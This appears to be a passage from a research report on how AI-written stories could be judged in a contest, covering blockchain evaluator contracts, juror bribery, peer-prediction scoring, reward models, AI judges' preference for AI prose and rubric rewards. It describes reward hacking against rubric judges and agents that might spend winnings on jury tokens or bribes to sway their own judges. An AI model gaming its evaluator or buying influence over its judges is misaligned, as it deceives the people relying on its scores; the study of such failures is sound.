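Some designs let one party judge the work instead of a jury. *ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard contract through which AI agents could hire one another on the Ethereum blockchain. The proposal dates from February 2026 and is still a draft. A client locks up the payment, and a provider submits a reference to the finished work. An *evaluator*, whom the client names at the start, then either marks the job complete, which pays the provider, or rejects it, which refunds the client. If the evaluator does nothing before the deadline, the client can reclaim the payment.

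Nobody can appeal the evaluator's decision. Crapis and colleagues warn that a malicious evaluator can approve or reject work arbitrarily, and for valuable jobs they recommend choosing evaluators with a reputation or a stake to lose. The client may name itself as the evaluator, and could then read a story, reject it, and keep both the text and the money. The sample code also creates a bias toward approval. It lets the operator set a fee for the evaluator but pays it only when the evaluator approves the work, so an independent evaluator who rejects a story earns nothing.

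The evaluator can be a smart contract, so a paid jury could fill the role. In the public forum thread on the draft, *ERC-8183*, one contributor suggests drawing evaluators at random from people who have staked money and taking the stake of those who judge badly. Another contributor points out that a contract can check that the evaluator and the provider have different addresses, but not that different people or agents control them. Taking a bad evaluator's stake also requires somebody to decide that the verdict was bad, which for a story is as hard as judging the story itself.

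### Horus and challenges to ambiguous work

In *Horus*, Shi and Joo (2025) propose a protocol for using challenges like UMA's on tasks that don't have a yes-or-no answer. An agent posts a bond when it takes on a task, then submits the result with supporting evidence. Anyone can challenge the result by posting a bond and an argument against it. The network then selects one or more verifiers, who have bonds of their own and rule for one side. Others can challenge that ruling, and the process continues until a ruling goes unchallenged.

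The central condition is

*B* > *F* / *P*,

where *B* is the bond, *F* is the cost of mounting a challenge and *P* is the probability that the result contains an error. If a challenge costs $5 and one result in ten is wrong, the bond has to exceed $50 for checking to be profitable on average. Requiring challengers to post a bond as well raises the figure. The condition ensures that somebody will want to check. Deterring a cheat also depends on how much the cheat could gain.

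Shi and Joo present Horus as an extension to "arbitrary tasks", but they assume that at least one participant can detect and demonstrate any error at a finite cost. They later limit the protocol to tasks that are "tractably falsifiable", and they report no experiments. A participant can demonstrate that software fails a test, but has no way to oblige a verifier to agree that a story is dull.

If somebody used Horus for stories anyway, *P* would become the probability that the verifiers dislike the story. Suppose they uphold one challenge in ten against conventional stories and four in ten against experimental ones, and every writer posts a $30 bond. If a challenge costs $5, challenging a conventional story isn't worthwhile because it wins only $3 on average, but challenging an experimental one wins $12. Professional challengers would therefore target experimental stories, including the good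 ones.

### A proven classifier with a jury for appeals

Esposito and colleagues combine a paid jury with a machine learning model. Their example is a landowner who earns carbon credits for keeping trees alive. A small neural network compares a new satellite photo with the last approved one, and a cryptographic proof shows that the network ran correctly. If the landowner disputes the result, a jury reviews it. The researchers built the network and the proofs but worked out the jury only in theory.

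Their test shows why an appeal might be needed. They trained two networks, with 463 and 23,365 parameters, on synthetic images, without aiming for high accuracy. They then gave both networks a pair of images in which the second showed fewer plants. Both similarity scores came with valid proofs, but the larger network's score was 0.07, correctly below the threshold of 0.5, while the smaller network's was 0.60, enough to approve the credits.

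The jury has two kinds of member. *Voters* receive images at random and risk small stakes. *Certifiers* choose which images to judge, risk more and receive 60% of the reward. If the certifiers produce no clear result, the voters decide alone. Each member has a reputation that rises by a point for matching the final verdict and falls by a point for missing it. With *s* as the stake, *r* as the reputation and α as a setting between 0 and 1, the weight of a vote is

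√*s* × (α√*r* + (1 − α)*r*).

Esposito and colleagues use the square root of the stake to stop rich members from dominating, but this works only if members don't split their stake among several accounts. With a reputation of 1, a member with 100 tokens in one account has ten times the weight of a member with one token, rather than a hundred times. If the rich member divides the 100 tokens among 25 accounts with four each, every account has a weight of 2, for a total of 50. A minimum stake limits the number of accounts but doesn't remove the advantage of splitting.

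Jurors can also ask for a heat map showing which parts of the photo influenced the network. Computing one takes about four seconds, but proving it correct took more than two hours of processor time. The researchers estimate that a proof would save computation only if at least about 2,250 jurors would otherwise each compute the map themselves.

For carbon credits, the jury's question has a fairly definite answer, since the trees are either there or not. In a story contest, an AI judge would take the network's place, and appeals would go to jurors whose tastes differ. The reputation rule would then give the most weight to jurors with the most typical tastes.

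### Why pay for agreement fails on taste

To isolate the effect of the incentive, suppose each story really is either good or bad, and 90% are good. Jurors read independently, and each forms the right opinion 70% of the time, whether the story is good or bad. A juror earns a reward when their vote matches another juror's.

Suppose 900 of 1,000 stories are good and 100 are bad, and an honest juror judges 70% of each kind correctly. She will find 270 of the good stories and 70 of the bad ones bad, so a story she finds bad still has a 79% chance of being good. A second honest juror would say "good" about 189 of those 270 good stories and 21 of those 70 bad ones, or 62% of the 340. If the first juror is paid for matching the second, she therefore does better by voting "good", even after reading the story and disliking it.

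A larger jury increases a dissenting juror's temptation to vote "good". If she has to match the majority of three other honest jurors, the probability that this majority says "good" is 0.67. With fifteen others it is 0.76, and with a very large jury it approaches 0.79. Appeals to bigger juries help correct random errors when everyone votes honestly, but they also make a juror who dissents honestly less likely to be paid.

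The other jurors can work this out too. If they all vote "good" whatever they read, a juror who does the same is certain to match them. Nobody then has a reason to read the story, and the unanimous vote gives no information about its quality.

In this set-up, if the other jurors vote honestly, a juror does best by voting honestly too only when their accuracy is higher than the share of the more common kind of story. If jurors are 70% accurate, this means that between 30% and 70% of the stories must be good. When more than 70% are good, a juror does better by always voting "good", and when fewer than 30% are good, by always voting "bad". The same system can work well on factual questions because jurors can be much more accurate. If anyone who looks up an election result gets it right 99% of the time, a juror can trust the evidence even when the result is a surprise.

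Real differences in taste make the problem worse. If a reader loves a story but knows most people will dislike it, even being certain of her own opinion gives her no reason to report it.

### Bribes and large holders

Paying jurors for agreement has another weakness, which Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, described in 2015 as the *p* + ε attack. Suppose a juror earns $10 for voting with the majority and nothing otherwise. An attacker who wants a bad story to win publicly offers $11 to anyone who votes "good" and ends up in the minority. A smart contract can hold the money, so jurors don't have to trust him.

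| | Majority votes "bad" | Majority votes "good" |
|---|---|---|
| Vote "bad" | $10 | $0 |
| Vote "good", no bribe | $0 | $10 |
| Vote "good", with bribe | $11 | $10 |

With the bribe, voting "good" pays more in both columns. If every juror votes "good", nobody is in the minority and the attacker pays nothing. In the name, *p* is the ordinary reward and ε is the small amount the attacker adds.

Kleros's appeals make the attack harder. Because early jurors' pay depends on the final ruling, the attacker has to convince them that he will win every appeal, and he has to be able to pay the losing voters on ever larger juries. A jury of three can have only one losing voter, but a jury of 127, five appeals later, can have 63. Jurors can also make him pay and still lose if slightly fewer than half accept the bribe and the rest vote honestly. But this requires strangers to coordinate, and each of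 them would prefer to be among those who accept.

An attacker can buy tokens to fill jury seats himself instead of bribing jurors. With 30% of the staked tokens, he would hold a majority on about 22% of three-member juries but only 5% of fifteen-member juries. With 60% of the tokens, the figures are 65% and 79%. Appeals to larger juries therefore protect against a large minority holder but help a majority holder. *SoK* describes a possible spiral in which a successful attack lowers the token's price, making the next attack cheaper.

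The last defence is a *fork*, in which the honest holders copy the whole system and remove the attacker's tokens from their copy. If the public moves to the copy, his tokens lose their value. This threat is credible when he has forced through an obvious falsehood, because outsiders can see which version is right. But if a captured jury gives a prize to a dull story, outsiders can't easily tell corruption from bad taste, and few people would abandon a working system over one verdict.

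### Peer prediction

A better payment rule rewards jurors for giving information rather than for agreeing. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2005) introduced this idea as *peer prediction*. The organiser uses one juror's vote to predict another juror's vote, and pays the first juror according to how accurate the prediction is.

In the example, the organiser starts with a 0.66 probability that a given juror will say "good". If the first juror says "good", the organiser's forecast for the other juror rises to 0.68, and if she says "bad", it drops to 0.62. She is paid according to how well this forecast predicts the other juror's vote, using a *proper scoring rule*, a formula under which the most accurate forecast has the best expected score. One such rule is the logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to the actual outcome. When she dislikes a story, 0.62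 is the accurate forecast, so saying "bad" gives her the best expected pay, even though the other juror will probably say "good".

The incentive is small because the two forecasts are similar. When she judges a story bad, voting honestly raises her expected score by only about 0.009 points. Reading each story and voting honestly gains her about 0.003 points more per story than always voting "good" without reading. To make four minutes of reading worth $1 to her, the organiser would have to pay about $320 per point. Her payment for a "good" vote would then vary by about $244 depending on one other juror's vote. Comparing her with several jurors and averaging the scores would reduce this variation.

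The organiser also has to know the share of good works and the jurors' accuracy in advance, and the jurors have to share those beliefs. For a story of a given quality, one juror's reading must not depend on another's. Collusion can also be a stable outcome. If all the jurors agree always to say "good", which is easier than judging honestly, each is certain to score −0.38, which is better than the honest jurors' average of −0.64. Later versions reduce this problem by comparing votes across several different works, so that jurors who always give the same vote earn nothing.

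### The Bayesian truth serum

Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data*, removed the need for the organiser to know the odds. Each juror gives a verdict and also estimates what share of the jury will give each verdict. The *information score* of a verdict is

log (actual share / average predicted share),

where the average is a geometric mean. A verdict scores above zero if it is more common than the jurors collectively predicted. A separate prediction score rewards jurors for accurate estimates.

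This works because people's own opinions affect how they expect others to vote. A juror who finds the story bad expects 38% of the jury to say "bad", while one who finds it good expects 32%. The average prediction is therefore always below 38%, so the juror who finds the story bad expects her opinion to be surprisingly common, meaning more common than the jury predicts on average.

The table below shows the information scores for the same juror in a very large jury where everyone else votes and predicts honestly. The last column uses the 79% probability that a story she dislikes is good.

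| Verdict | If the story is good | If the story is bad | Average after a bad reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Good" | +0.06 | −0.75 | −0.11 |
| "Bad" | −0.11 | +0.66 | +0.05 |

A "bad" vote usually loses a little, but it gains a lot when the story really is bad. A juror who dislikes the story averages about +0.05 by voting "bad" and about −0.11 by voting "good". A juror who likes the story also does better by voting honestly, averaging +0.02 for "good" and −0.08 for "bad".

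The proof still assumes that jurors start from the same beliefs, that their readings are independent given the story's quality, and that the jury is large. A jury of three is far too small, because a single vote changes the shares by a third. The proof also assumes that jurors care only about their average score and do not collude. If they all say "good" and predict that everyone will, their information score is zero, while an honest jury averages +0.03. But Prelec's scheme has a zero-sum version, in which the jurors pay one another and the organiser pays nothing. Its prediction scores cancel the honest jury's advantage, so jurors lose nothing on average by colluding.

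Neither method can correct a bias that the jurors share, because the scoring rule rewards reports that help to predict other readers' reports, and an honest report that reflects the shared bias does so. The methods can still stop jurors from adding a new bias by misreporting.

### Peer prediction for language models

Written reviews used to be almost impossible to score this way because they are harder to predict than votes, but a language model can now supply the probabilities. Xu, Lu, Schoenebeck and Kong (2025) used one in *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard* to estimate how much information one review of a scientific paper carries about another review of the same paper.

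*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) applies peer prediction to evaluating and training language models. Two models, the source and the target, answer the same question. A third model, the expert, receives some earlier questions with both models' answers, then predicts the target's new answer with and without the source's new answer. The source scores well if its answer raised the probability the expert assigned to the target's answer, so the method needs no answer key.

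In the story contest, the source and target could be two AI reviewers of the same story. A remark that the lighthouse keeper's motive disappears halfway through would earn money if it helped the expert predict the other review. A statement that the story is about a lighthouse keeper would earn money for the same reason. To prevent this, the organiser can show the expert a summary beforehand, so that repeating the plot adds no information.

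Independence is harder to arrange. Two copies of the same model are likely to share habits that have nothing to do with the story, such as praising every ambiguous ending. Each copy's praise then predicts the other's very well. Using models from different developers helps to the extent that the models' habits differ.

### Selection with a paid jury

A successful contest can remove its jurors' incentive to vote honestly. Suppose half of the stories are good in the first round. A juror with 70% accuracy then earns more by voting honestly, even if paid for agreement. As the organiser copies the winners, the share of good stories rises. Once it passes 70%, the juror earns more by approving everything. The scores may then look excellent, but all hundred stories tie, so the organiser is choosing ten at random.

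Paying jurors to agree with each other can penalise original work. Suppose 45% of readers would love a strange story and 80% would mildly like a conventional one. If jurors receive a flat fee and vote honestly, the stories get 45% and 80% approval, and the organiser can see that the strange story has a following. If jurors are paid for agreement and know roughly how opinion divides, those who love the strange story vote against it, and its approval falls towards zero. Agents that write like everyone else then get copied, which makes the next unusual story look even stranger. Peer prediction and the truth serum could restore the 45% approval, but the organiser would still have to decide what to do with a story that divides readers.

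The verdicts are also coarse and slow. A jury of three that votes yes or no can give a story only four different totals, so late in a contest most stories will tie for the highest total. If each of fifty rounds ended in a token vote like UMA's, the voting alone would take 100 to 200 days.

Agents that can keep what they earn could also use it to influence the juries. The agents in the Spore.fun experiment had their own cryptocurrency wallets. An agent with a wallet could stake tokens to sit on the juries that judge it, or offer a *p* + ε bribe and pay nothing if the bribe succeeds. No agent has to plan this at first, because random variation might give one of them instructions that lead it to spend its prize money on jury tokens. If its stories then win more often, the organiser will copy those instructions along with its prose. A rule against entrants holding tokens would be hard to enforce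 because the contract has no record of which agent controls each address.

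## Learned evaluators: reward models and AI judges

Panels, public votes and paid juries all need people to read the stories, which is slow or expensive in a contest with 5,000 entries. A *learned evaluator* is a model that scores the stories instead. It can be a reward model or an *AI judge*, which is a general language model prompted to evaluate them. Both are fast and cheap enough to score every story in every round.

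### Training a reward model on pairs

The training data are usually pairs of works, with a record of which one people preferred. The developer starts from an existing language model and adds a final layer that turns its reading of a story into a single number, *r*. For each pair, training adjusts the model to reduce the loss

−log σ(*r*_preferred − *r*_rejected),

where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^−*x*). The σ term is the Bradley-Terry probability that the preferred story wins. If the model gives the preferred story 2 and the other story 1, this probability is 73% and the loss is 0.31. If it gives them the opposite scores, the probability is 27% and the loss is 1.31, so training corrects the model more strongly. Once trained, the model can score one story at a time, and a hundred stories need only a hundred readings.

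*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) takes its story pairs from a Reddit forum where people write stories in response to a prompt and readers vote for their favorites. Raw vote counts favor older stories, which have had more time to collect votes, so the researchers kept a pair only if the newer story was more popular, with a difference in votes of at least 25%. They also dropped stories with fewer than ten votes. The longer story had won in 65% of the remaining pairs, so they removed pairs until length did not predict the winner. This left 43,827 pairs for training and 2,480 more recent ones for testing.

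Cleaning the data mattered more than the quantity of it. A small reward model trained on a much larger set without the rule about dates levelled off at about 65% accuracy. Without the length correction, accuracy levelled off at 70%, and the model mostly picked the longer story.

### Asking a general model for a verdict

An AI judge needs only instructions. In one of Fein and colleagues' prompts, the judge receives two stories and a list of qualities such as imagery, tension and insight, then writes a brief comparison and names the better story. In another, it reads a description of the forum and says which story would get more votes. The researchers tried six prompts on 500 training pairs and kept the most accurate one for each family of models. Judges can favour a story because of its position in the prompt, so the researchers presented every pair in both orders.

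A judge can also score each story on its own. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) gave their judge one story at a time with the definition of one quality, such as surprise, and asked for a score from 1 to 5, a short justification and a supporting excerpt. They had first asked for scores on all 11 qualities in a single reply, but the scores tended to rise and fall together, so they asked about each quality in a fresh session.

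Wolfe's *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL* lists other known faults of AI judges: they tend to give longer texts higher scores, overrate their own output, and struggle to evaluate answers to problems they can't solve themselves.

### What 78% agreement is worth

On the LitBench test pairs, the best trained models agreed with readers 78% of the time. The best untrained judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agreed 73% of the time, and the weakest small open model 58%. The untrained judges date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, so current ones may well do better. Training a model to write out its reasoning before the verdict lowered its agreement with readers to 72%, although such reasoning usually helps with mathematics and programming.

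To predict how a selector would perform with these evaluators, the organiser needs the correlation ρ between score and quality. If both follow bell curves and the pairs are random, an accuracy of *a* corresponds to

ρ = sin(π(*a* − 0.5)).

That gives a correlation of about 0.77 for the trained models and 0.66 for the best untrained judge. But LitBench's filter had removed the close pairs, which are the hardest to judge, so accuracy on the remaining pairs overstates the correlation. The table shows how large this effect would be if the filter had kept only the half of the pairs with the largest differences in quality.

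| Accuracy on test pairs | ρ if pairs are random | ρ if only the clearer half remains | Expected quality of the winner among 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78% | 0.77 | 0.54 | 1.93 or 1.35 |
| 73% | 0.66 | 0.45 | 1.66 or 1.12 |

As before, the last column is in standard deviations above the average story. Noise in the votes, by contrast, can make the evaluators look less accurate than they are. As Fein and colleagues acknowledge, people vote for social reasons as well as literary ones, so some of the evaluators' apparent errors may be errors in the votes.

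The results of a further experiment were much less favourable. Fein and colleagues had two OpenAI models write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, used their trained reward model to select the highest- and lowest-scoring story for each prompt, and showed these pairs to 46 readers. The readers chose the higher-scoring story 57% of the time and the lower-scoring one 41% of the time, while the best untrained judge did no better than chance. Fein and colleagues take this as evidence that their reward model also works on new AI-written stories.

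The evaluator works, but only barely. The top and bottom of 64 stories are about 4.7 standard deviations apart in score. If the correlation had been 0.77, readers would have preferred the top story nearly every time. The actual result implies a correlation of only about 0.06 with a single reader's verdict. Individual verdicts are noisy, and correcting for this might double or triple the figure. Stories that the same model writes for the same prompt may also differ little in quality, leaving the evaluator little to detect. But entries in the late rounds of a contest among similar agents also differ little in quality.

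### A reward model trained on expert edits

Reddit votes measure popularity. In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) instead trained a small model on 1,282 AI-written paragraphs and professional writers' edited versions of them. Each edited version counts as better than its original, and both have a score from 1 to 10. The model matched 74% of 4,729 judgements of writing quality from five datasets, compared with 64% for OpenAI's o3 and 41% for GPT-4o, where random guessing would match about 50%.

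Another model then produced 20 edited versions of each of 100 AI-written drafts, and the reward model selected the highest-scoring version of each. Nine experienced writers ranked this version against the original draft and a randomly chosen edit. The selected version had an average rank of 1.58, ahead of 2.09 for the random edit and 2.26 for the draft. The writers preferred the higher-scoring version in 66% of all comparisons, and in 72% of those where the scores differed by more than a point.

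When two versions scored within half a point of each other, an individual expert preferred the higher-scoring one only 55% of the time, compared with 80% when they were more than three points apart. In a contest, the model can therefore help remove weak stories early, but it is little better than chance at choosing between stories with similar scores.

The reward model may have learned to recognise AI prose as well as bad prose. On a dataset that pairs human text with AI text, it scored almost perfectly, but so did Pangram, the AI detector from the prize disputes, which does not measure quality. On pairs of human texts in which a student had imitated an award-winning author, the reward model scored 67%, about the same as o3. On crowd votes between AI answers, it scored 51%. In a contest where AI agents write every story, an evaluator like this would reward agents for hiding the usual signs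 of AI writing. That might improve the stories, or it might just make them harder to identify as AI writing.

### A second benchmark and a different ranking

In *STORYALIGN*, Xia, Peng and colleagues (2026) built a test in which an evaluator picks the best story from each of 1,133 sets of four. Guessing would score 25%. GPT-4o, the best existing evaluator, scored 66.3%, and a reward model the team trained on about 100,000 pairs scored 75.0%. The expert-edit model of Chakrabarty and colleagues scored 24.0%.

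An evaluator can therefore lead on one benchmark and perform at chance on another. One possible reason is how Xia and colleagues obtained their correct answers. Four AI models scored the stories, and people checked the resulting ranking. They ranked the stories from scratch only when the models strongly disagreed. If the checkers mostly accepted the models' ranking, the answers partly reflect the models' scoring, and an evaluator trained to give AI prose low scores would do badly. The organiser should find out whose judgement a benchmark represents before choosing an evaluator by its score.

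Xia and colleagues also compared story sets written entirely by AI models with sets in which a human wrote the best story and AI models wrote the rest. Existing evaluators did significantly worse on the sets with a human story. The new reward model did better, but about 30,000 of its training pairs had taught it to prefer a human story to an AI's altered version. The researchers had assumed that the human version was better and checked this on 20 examples.

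Their best evidence comes from a test in which one AI model wrote all the stories, so a reward model could not do well just by telling human from AI text. The AI wrote 16 stories for each of about 100 premises, and people ranked them. Different reward models then each selected one story per premise. The new model's choice was worse than a rival's in fewer than 30% of cases.

### Do AI judges favour AI text?

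A judge that usually prefers AI text may be unbiased, because the AI text may be better. Showing bias requires comparing the judge's verdicts with human verdicts on the same texts. In a blind test that Salinas (2026) describes, contract law instructors wrote questions and answers, then chose the better answer in pairs written by colleagues and AI models. They preferred the AI answers about 75% of the time, so an AI judge with the same preference would have agreed with the experts.

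Tutone and colleagues had readers and an AI judge rate 100 human stories and 100 stories by five recent AI models. Readers gave the two groups similar scores. For creativity, the human stories averaged 3.16 out of 5 and the AI stories 3.27, a difference well within chance. The AI stories scored significantly higher with readers only on authenticity and elaboration. The AI judge, which was not told who wrote each story, gave the AI stories significantly higher scores on all 11 qualities, and gave every AI story 5 out of 5 for creativity.

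The judge's scores varied more on the human stories but still agreed poorly with readers' scores. The rank correlation (Kendall's tau, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match) was highest for elaboration, at 0.31. It was 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise.

The study has several weaknesses. It used a single judge, Llama 3.3 70B, far from the strongest model available in 2026. Each story had only about 2.2 human ratings. If one reader's reliability is 0.3, as with the poets, even a perfect judge's scores would have a correlation of only about 0.7 with the average of those ratings, so some of the disagreement between the judge and the readers comes from noise in the readers' ratings. Most readers were native Italian speakers, and many may have read the human stories in an AI translation, which could have hidden some differences in style. These weaknesses don't explain why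 the judge gave all the AI stories full marks.

Meta tested stronger judges in September 2026, according to Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026). The researchers removed a section, such as the introduction, from published computer science papers and had an AI model write a replacement of about the same length. AI judges then compared the replacement with the original in both orders. They preferred the AI version in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on which model wrote and which judged. When one of the models also wrote its own scoring criteria, the AI version won every time. The criteria tended to penalise experts' deliberate omissions and reward broad, fluent coverage.

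These figures measure bias only if the expert originals were better. That is a reasonable assumption for published papers but not a certain one, as the law answers show. Chakrabarty and colleagues have more direct evidence from a dataset in which the human text was always better. GPT-4o picked the human text only 7.5% of the time. In one example, a model chose its own paragraph over one by the Nobel laureate Annie Ernaux, citing its own paragraph's "emotional depth".

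A blogger who drafts his essays with AI found a similar gap in a small blind comparison of human paragraphs and AI rewrites. He preferred the human version in 90% of cases, while an AI judge preferred it in 5%. This is only one person's taste, but it shows how strongly a judge can disagree with the reader it is supposed to represent. Reversing the judge's verdicts would not solve the problem, because the lowest-scoring of many drafts may be a bad one.

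### Meta's proposed fix

The Meta researchers responded by changing how the scoring criteria are written. They collected expert passages and AI alternatives, then revised the instructions for generating criteria until the expert passages scored higher. On papers not used in this process, the expert passages scored 4.2 lower than the AI alternatives on average before the revisions and 2.76 higher after seven of them. The researchers then trained a writing model against the new criteria. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), part of a longer Meta report, describes the method.

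On the learned criteria, with human writing set at 10, the model's stories improved from 2.8 to 8.2. Its Wikipedia articles improved only from 2.7 to 4.0, below every leading model the researchers tested. The scoring criteria come from the same method as the training, so human judgements are more important evidence, but there were only 38. According to Novaknown, people preferred the trained model to its untrained version in 16 of 18 comparisons of paper sections and 19 of 20 comparisons of stories. The researchers judged the paper sections themselves, using their own papers. These are large improvements, but none of the comparisons was with human writing, so they don't show that the model writes as well as an expert.

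### Marking a class and choosing among finalists

Marking school essays should be easier for an AI judge than judging a writing contest, because pupils differ widely in ability. Suppose the judge's errors have a standard deviation of one point. If essay quality in a class has a standard deviation of two points, the judge will put a random pair in the right order 85% of the time. Among contest finalists, whose quality has a standard deviation of only half a point, the same judge will be right 65% of the time. Accuracy measured on a mixed class is therefore weak evidence of how well the judge can choose between good stories.

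Ordinary marking is also less likely to amplify a judge's errors, because pupils aren't selected and copied according to their marks. But when pupils use AI to write their work, the judge's bias towards AI prose becomes a problem in schools too. Fenollosa, a teacher who compared his own marks with an AI model's, writes on his blog that the model gave inflated scores to reports students had written with AI. This is an anecdote from one course, but it matches the results for stories and papers.

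### What a selector does with a judge's taste

A consistent preference for one style is an inheritable bias, the *B* of the earlier equations. The ratings that Tutone and colleagues collected suggest which preference would be inherited. Readers' creativity scores were most closely related to qualities such as novelty, originality and surprise, while the judge's were most closely related to elaboration and had no relationship with surprise. A contest with this judge would therefore favour detailed stories without selecting for surprise.

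The contest would probably also become less varied. Tutone and colleagues used the judge's own model to measure how predictable each story was, word by word. The judge tended to give less predictable stories lower scores on all 11 qualities, including originality and novelty, where the correlations were moderate. If the organiser copies the highest-scoring stories, the unusual ones disappear first, and later rounds lose the variation they need to improve.

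This may also help agents that run on the same model as the judge, since a model tends to assign high probability to its own prose. Suppose half of the 100 agents use the judge's model and write no better than the others, but the judge scores them half a standard deviation higher. They will take about seven of the ten winning places in the first round. If copying restores the original spread of scores within each group, their share of the contest will rise from 50% to 71%, then 86%, then 94% over three rounds. The average score will also rise, although the stories will be no better.

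Using a judge from a different developer can reduce this advantage, but it does not remove the wider preference for AI prose. When Meta used Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 as both writers and judges, the lowest rate of preference for AI prose was 63.5%, so averaging the two judges' verdicts would not remove the preference either.

Llama 3.3 gave every AI story 5 out of 5 for creativity, and a judge that does this cannot distinguish between the agents. Asking it to compare stories in pairs forces it to make distinctions, but they may not be the ones readers would make.

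### An AI critic inside a selection loop

Li and colleagues used AI critics to help select a different kind of creative work, tests for AI research agents. An AI agent wrote a set of ten problems and revised it over ten rounds. Other models tried to solve each version, and the agent based its next attempt on the version with the lowest scores. Low scores can mean that the problems are hard in an interesting way or that they are broken, so a version had to pass five AI critics before the agent could build on it. The critics checked, among other things, whether the problems were correct, solvable and useful.

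The critics found real faults, each of which a person could confirm by opening the files. One set of problems included notes that gave away the answers. Another used well-known programming mistakes that the solvers had probably memorised. In a third case, the agent cited a book chapter, but the file it had saved was a copy of a university home page.

The critics did not make up for the lack of human direction. When the agent chose its own topic and worked without human help, a solver running on the agent's own model still scored 90 out of 100, so the test could barely distinguish strong models. When a person specified in detail what to test and supplied the source material, the same solver scored 43.5 on a test about whether authors had answered their reviewers' objections. Claude Opus 5, which took no part in the loop, scored 98.0 on the agent's own test and 65.9 on the directed one. The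 comparison rests on a single unassisted run, and the two tests covered different topics. However, when the agent was given a one-sentence instruction on the directed test's topic, Opus 5 scored 83.1 on the resulting test.

The researchers got a fair measure of difficulty by keeping Opus 5 out of the loop, because the agent could not tune its problems to defeat that model. The approvals had no comparable safeguard. The agent, one of its two solvers and all five critics ran on the same model, Muse Spark 1.1, so any fault that this model tends to overlook could pass every stage.

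## Rubrics: splitting quality into separate checks

If an AI judge gives a story 7.8 out of 10, the organiser can't tell what the points were for. A rubric replaces the single score with a list of criteria, and the judge decides only whether the story meets each one. Examiners have long marked essays this way. Developers now also use rubrics to train language models, with the rubric score serving as a selector's fitness score.

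### Scoring a story on five criteria

Each criterion *k* has a weight *w*ₖ. The judge's verdict *c*ₖ is 1 if the story meets the criterion and 0 if it does not. The score is the share of the total weight that the story earns:

score = Σ *w*ₖ*c*ₖ / Σ *w*ₖ.

One of the lighthouse stories might do as follows.

| Criterion | Weight | Met? | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| The keeper wants something specific | 3 | Yes | 3 |
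| The ending follows from a choice the keeper makes | 3 | No | 0 |
| The lighthouse affects what happens | 2 | Yes | 2 |
| The story has at least three precise physical details | 1 | Yes | 1 |
| The story avoids stock phrases | 1 | No | 0 |

The story earns 6 of the 10 points, so its score is 0.6. The last criterion rewards the absence of a fault. Some rubrics instead list faults with negative weights and give the points when the fault is absent, which has the same effect.

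Narrow questions leave a judge less room for its own taste than a broad one such as "How good is this story?" A writer who disagrees with the score can also see which verdict to dispute. The organiser also has to state in advance how much each quality counts.

But a selector uses only the total score. Cutting the stock phrases would raise this story's score to 0.7, and giving it a proper ending would raise it to 0.9. If cutting the phrases is ten times easier, most agents will do that first. The five criteria also allow only eleven different scores, so ties at the top will be common late in a contest.

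### Training language models on rubric scores

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used rubric scores to train a 7-billion-parameter model on about 20,000 medical and 20,000 scientific questions. For each question, a stronger model used a reference answer to write a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria. The model being trained then wrote 16 answers, a judge scored them, and training made the higher-scoring answers more likely.

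The baseline used the same training, but GPT-4o-mini scored each answer from 1 to 10 without a rubric. In relative terms, the best rubric method beat this baseline by up to 31% on HealthBench (5,000 clinical conversations with rubrics written by physicians) and by 7% on GPQA-Diamond (difficult multiple-choice science questions).

The HealthBench figure probably overstates the method's benefit, because HealthBench is itself a rubric test and GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and evaluation. GPQA-Diamond has known correct answers, so the smaller gain there is better evidence that the model improved.

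Some of the benefit came from the reference answers. In a further test on 1,000 HealthBench conversations, the baseline scored 23.9%. The score rose to 31.7% when the judge had a reference answer but no rubric, and to 32.0% when it had a rubric written without a reference answer. Rubrics based on a reference answer reached 35.9%, slightly above the 34.8% for rubrics written by humans. A story has no reference answer, so the setup that scored 32.0% is the closest to what a story contest could use.

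The method that did best overall showed the judge the whole rubric and asked for one mark from 1 to 10, rather than using the weighted sum. Gunjal and colleagues describe fixed weights as easier to interpret but sometimes brittle. A rubric that applied the same criteria to every question, such as whether the answer was concise, did worse than rubrics written for each question.

### Credit for criteria that were not met

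A rubric score can rise without an improvement in quality, either because the judge credits criteria that the answer does not meet or because the rubric omits something important. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) measured these two failures separately.

To study the judge's errors, the researchers trained models against either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three leading models from different companies served as reference judges and checked the same answers against the same rubrics. Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had newly credited and calculated the share, by weight, that all three reference judges rejected.

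With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. The share also rose by about 25 points for two larger models trained against the weak judge on medical questions, so the problem was not confined to small models.

Part of the rise could occur even if the judge's error rate never changed. Suppose a model's answer fails 100 criteria, and in each period the judge wrongly credits 10% of those the model still fails. If the model learns to meet 14 criteria in the first period, about 38% of the new credits are false. If it learns to meet only five more in the next period, about 62% of that period's new credits are false. But the weak judge's scores kept rising after the reference judges' scores had levelled off, so the total amount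 of false credit grew too.

Mahmoud and colleagues had AI models classify 53,447 false credits and found three recurring types of error. The examples here apply them to the lighthouse story:

- *Partial credit for a compound criterion* (36%). The criterion requires the keeper to make a choice and the choice to cause the ending. The judge finds the choice and ignores the ending.
- *Treating implied content as stated* (35%). The criterion requires the story to say why the keeper stays. The story never does, but the judge thinks of a plausible reason and credits it.
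- *Imprecise matching* (29%). The criterion requires a storm to damage the lamp. The judge accepts a storm that damages a boat, or any bad weather.

Replacing the weak judge with the strong one reduced the number of errors to about a seventh, but the proportion of each type of error stayed nearly the same.

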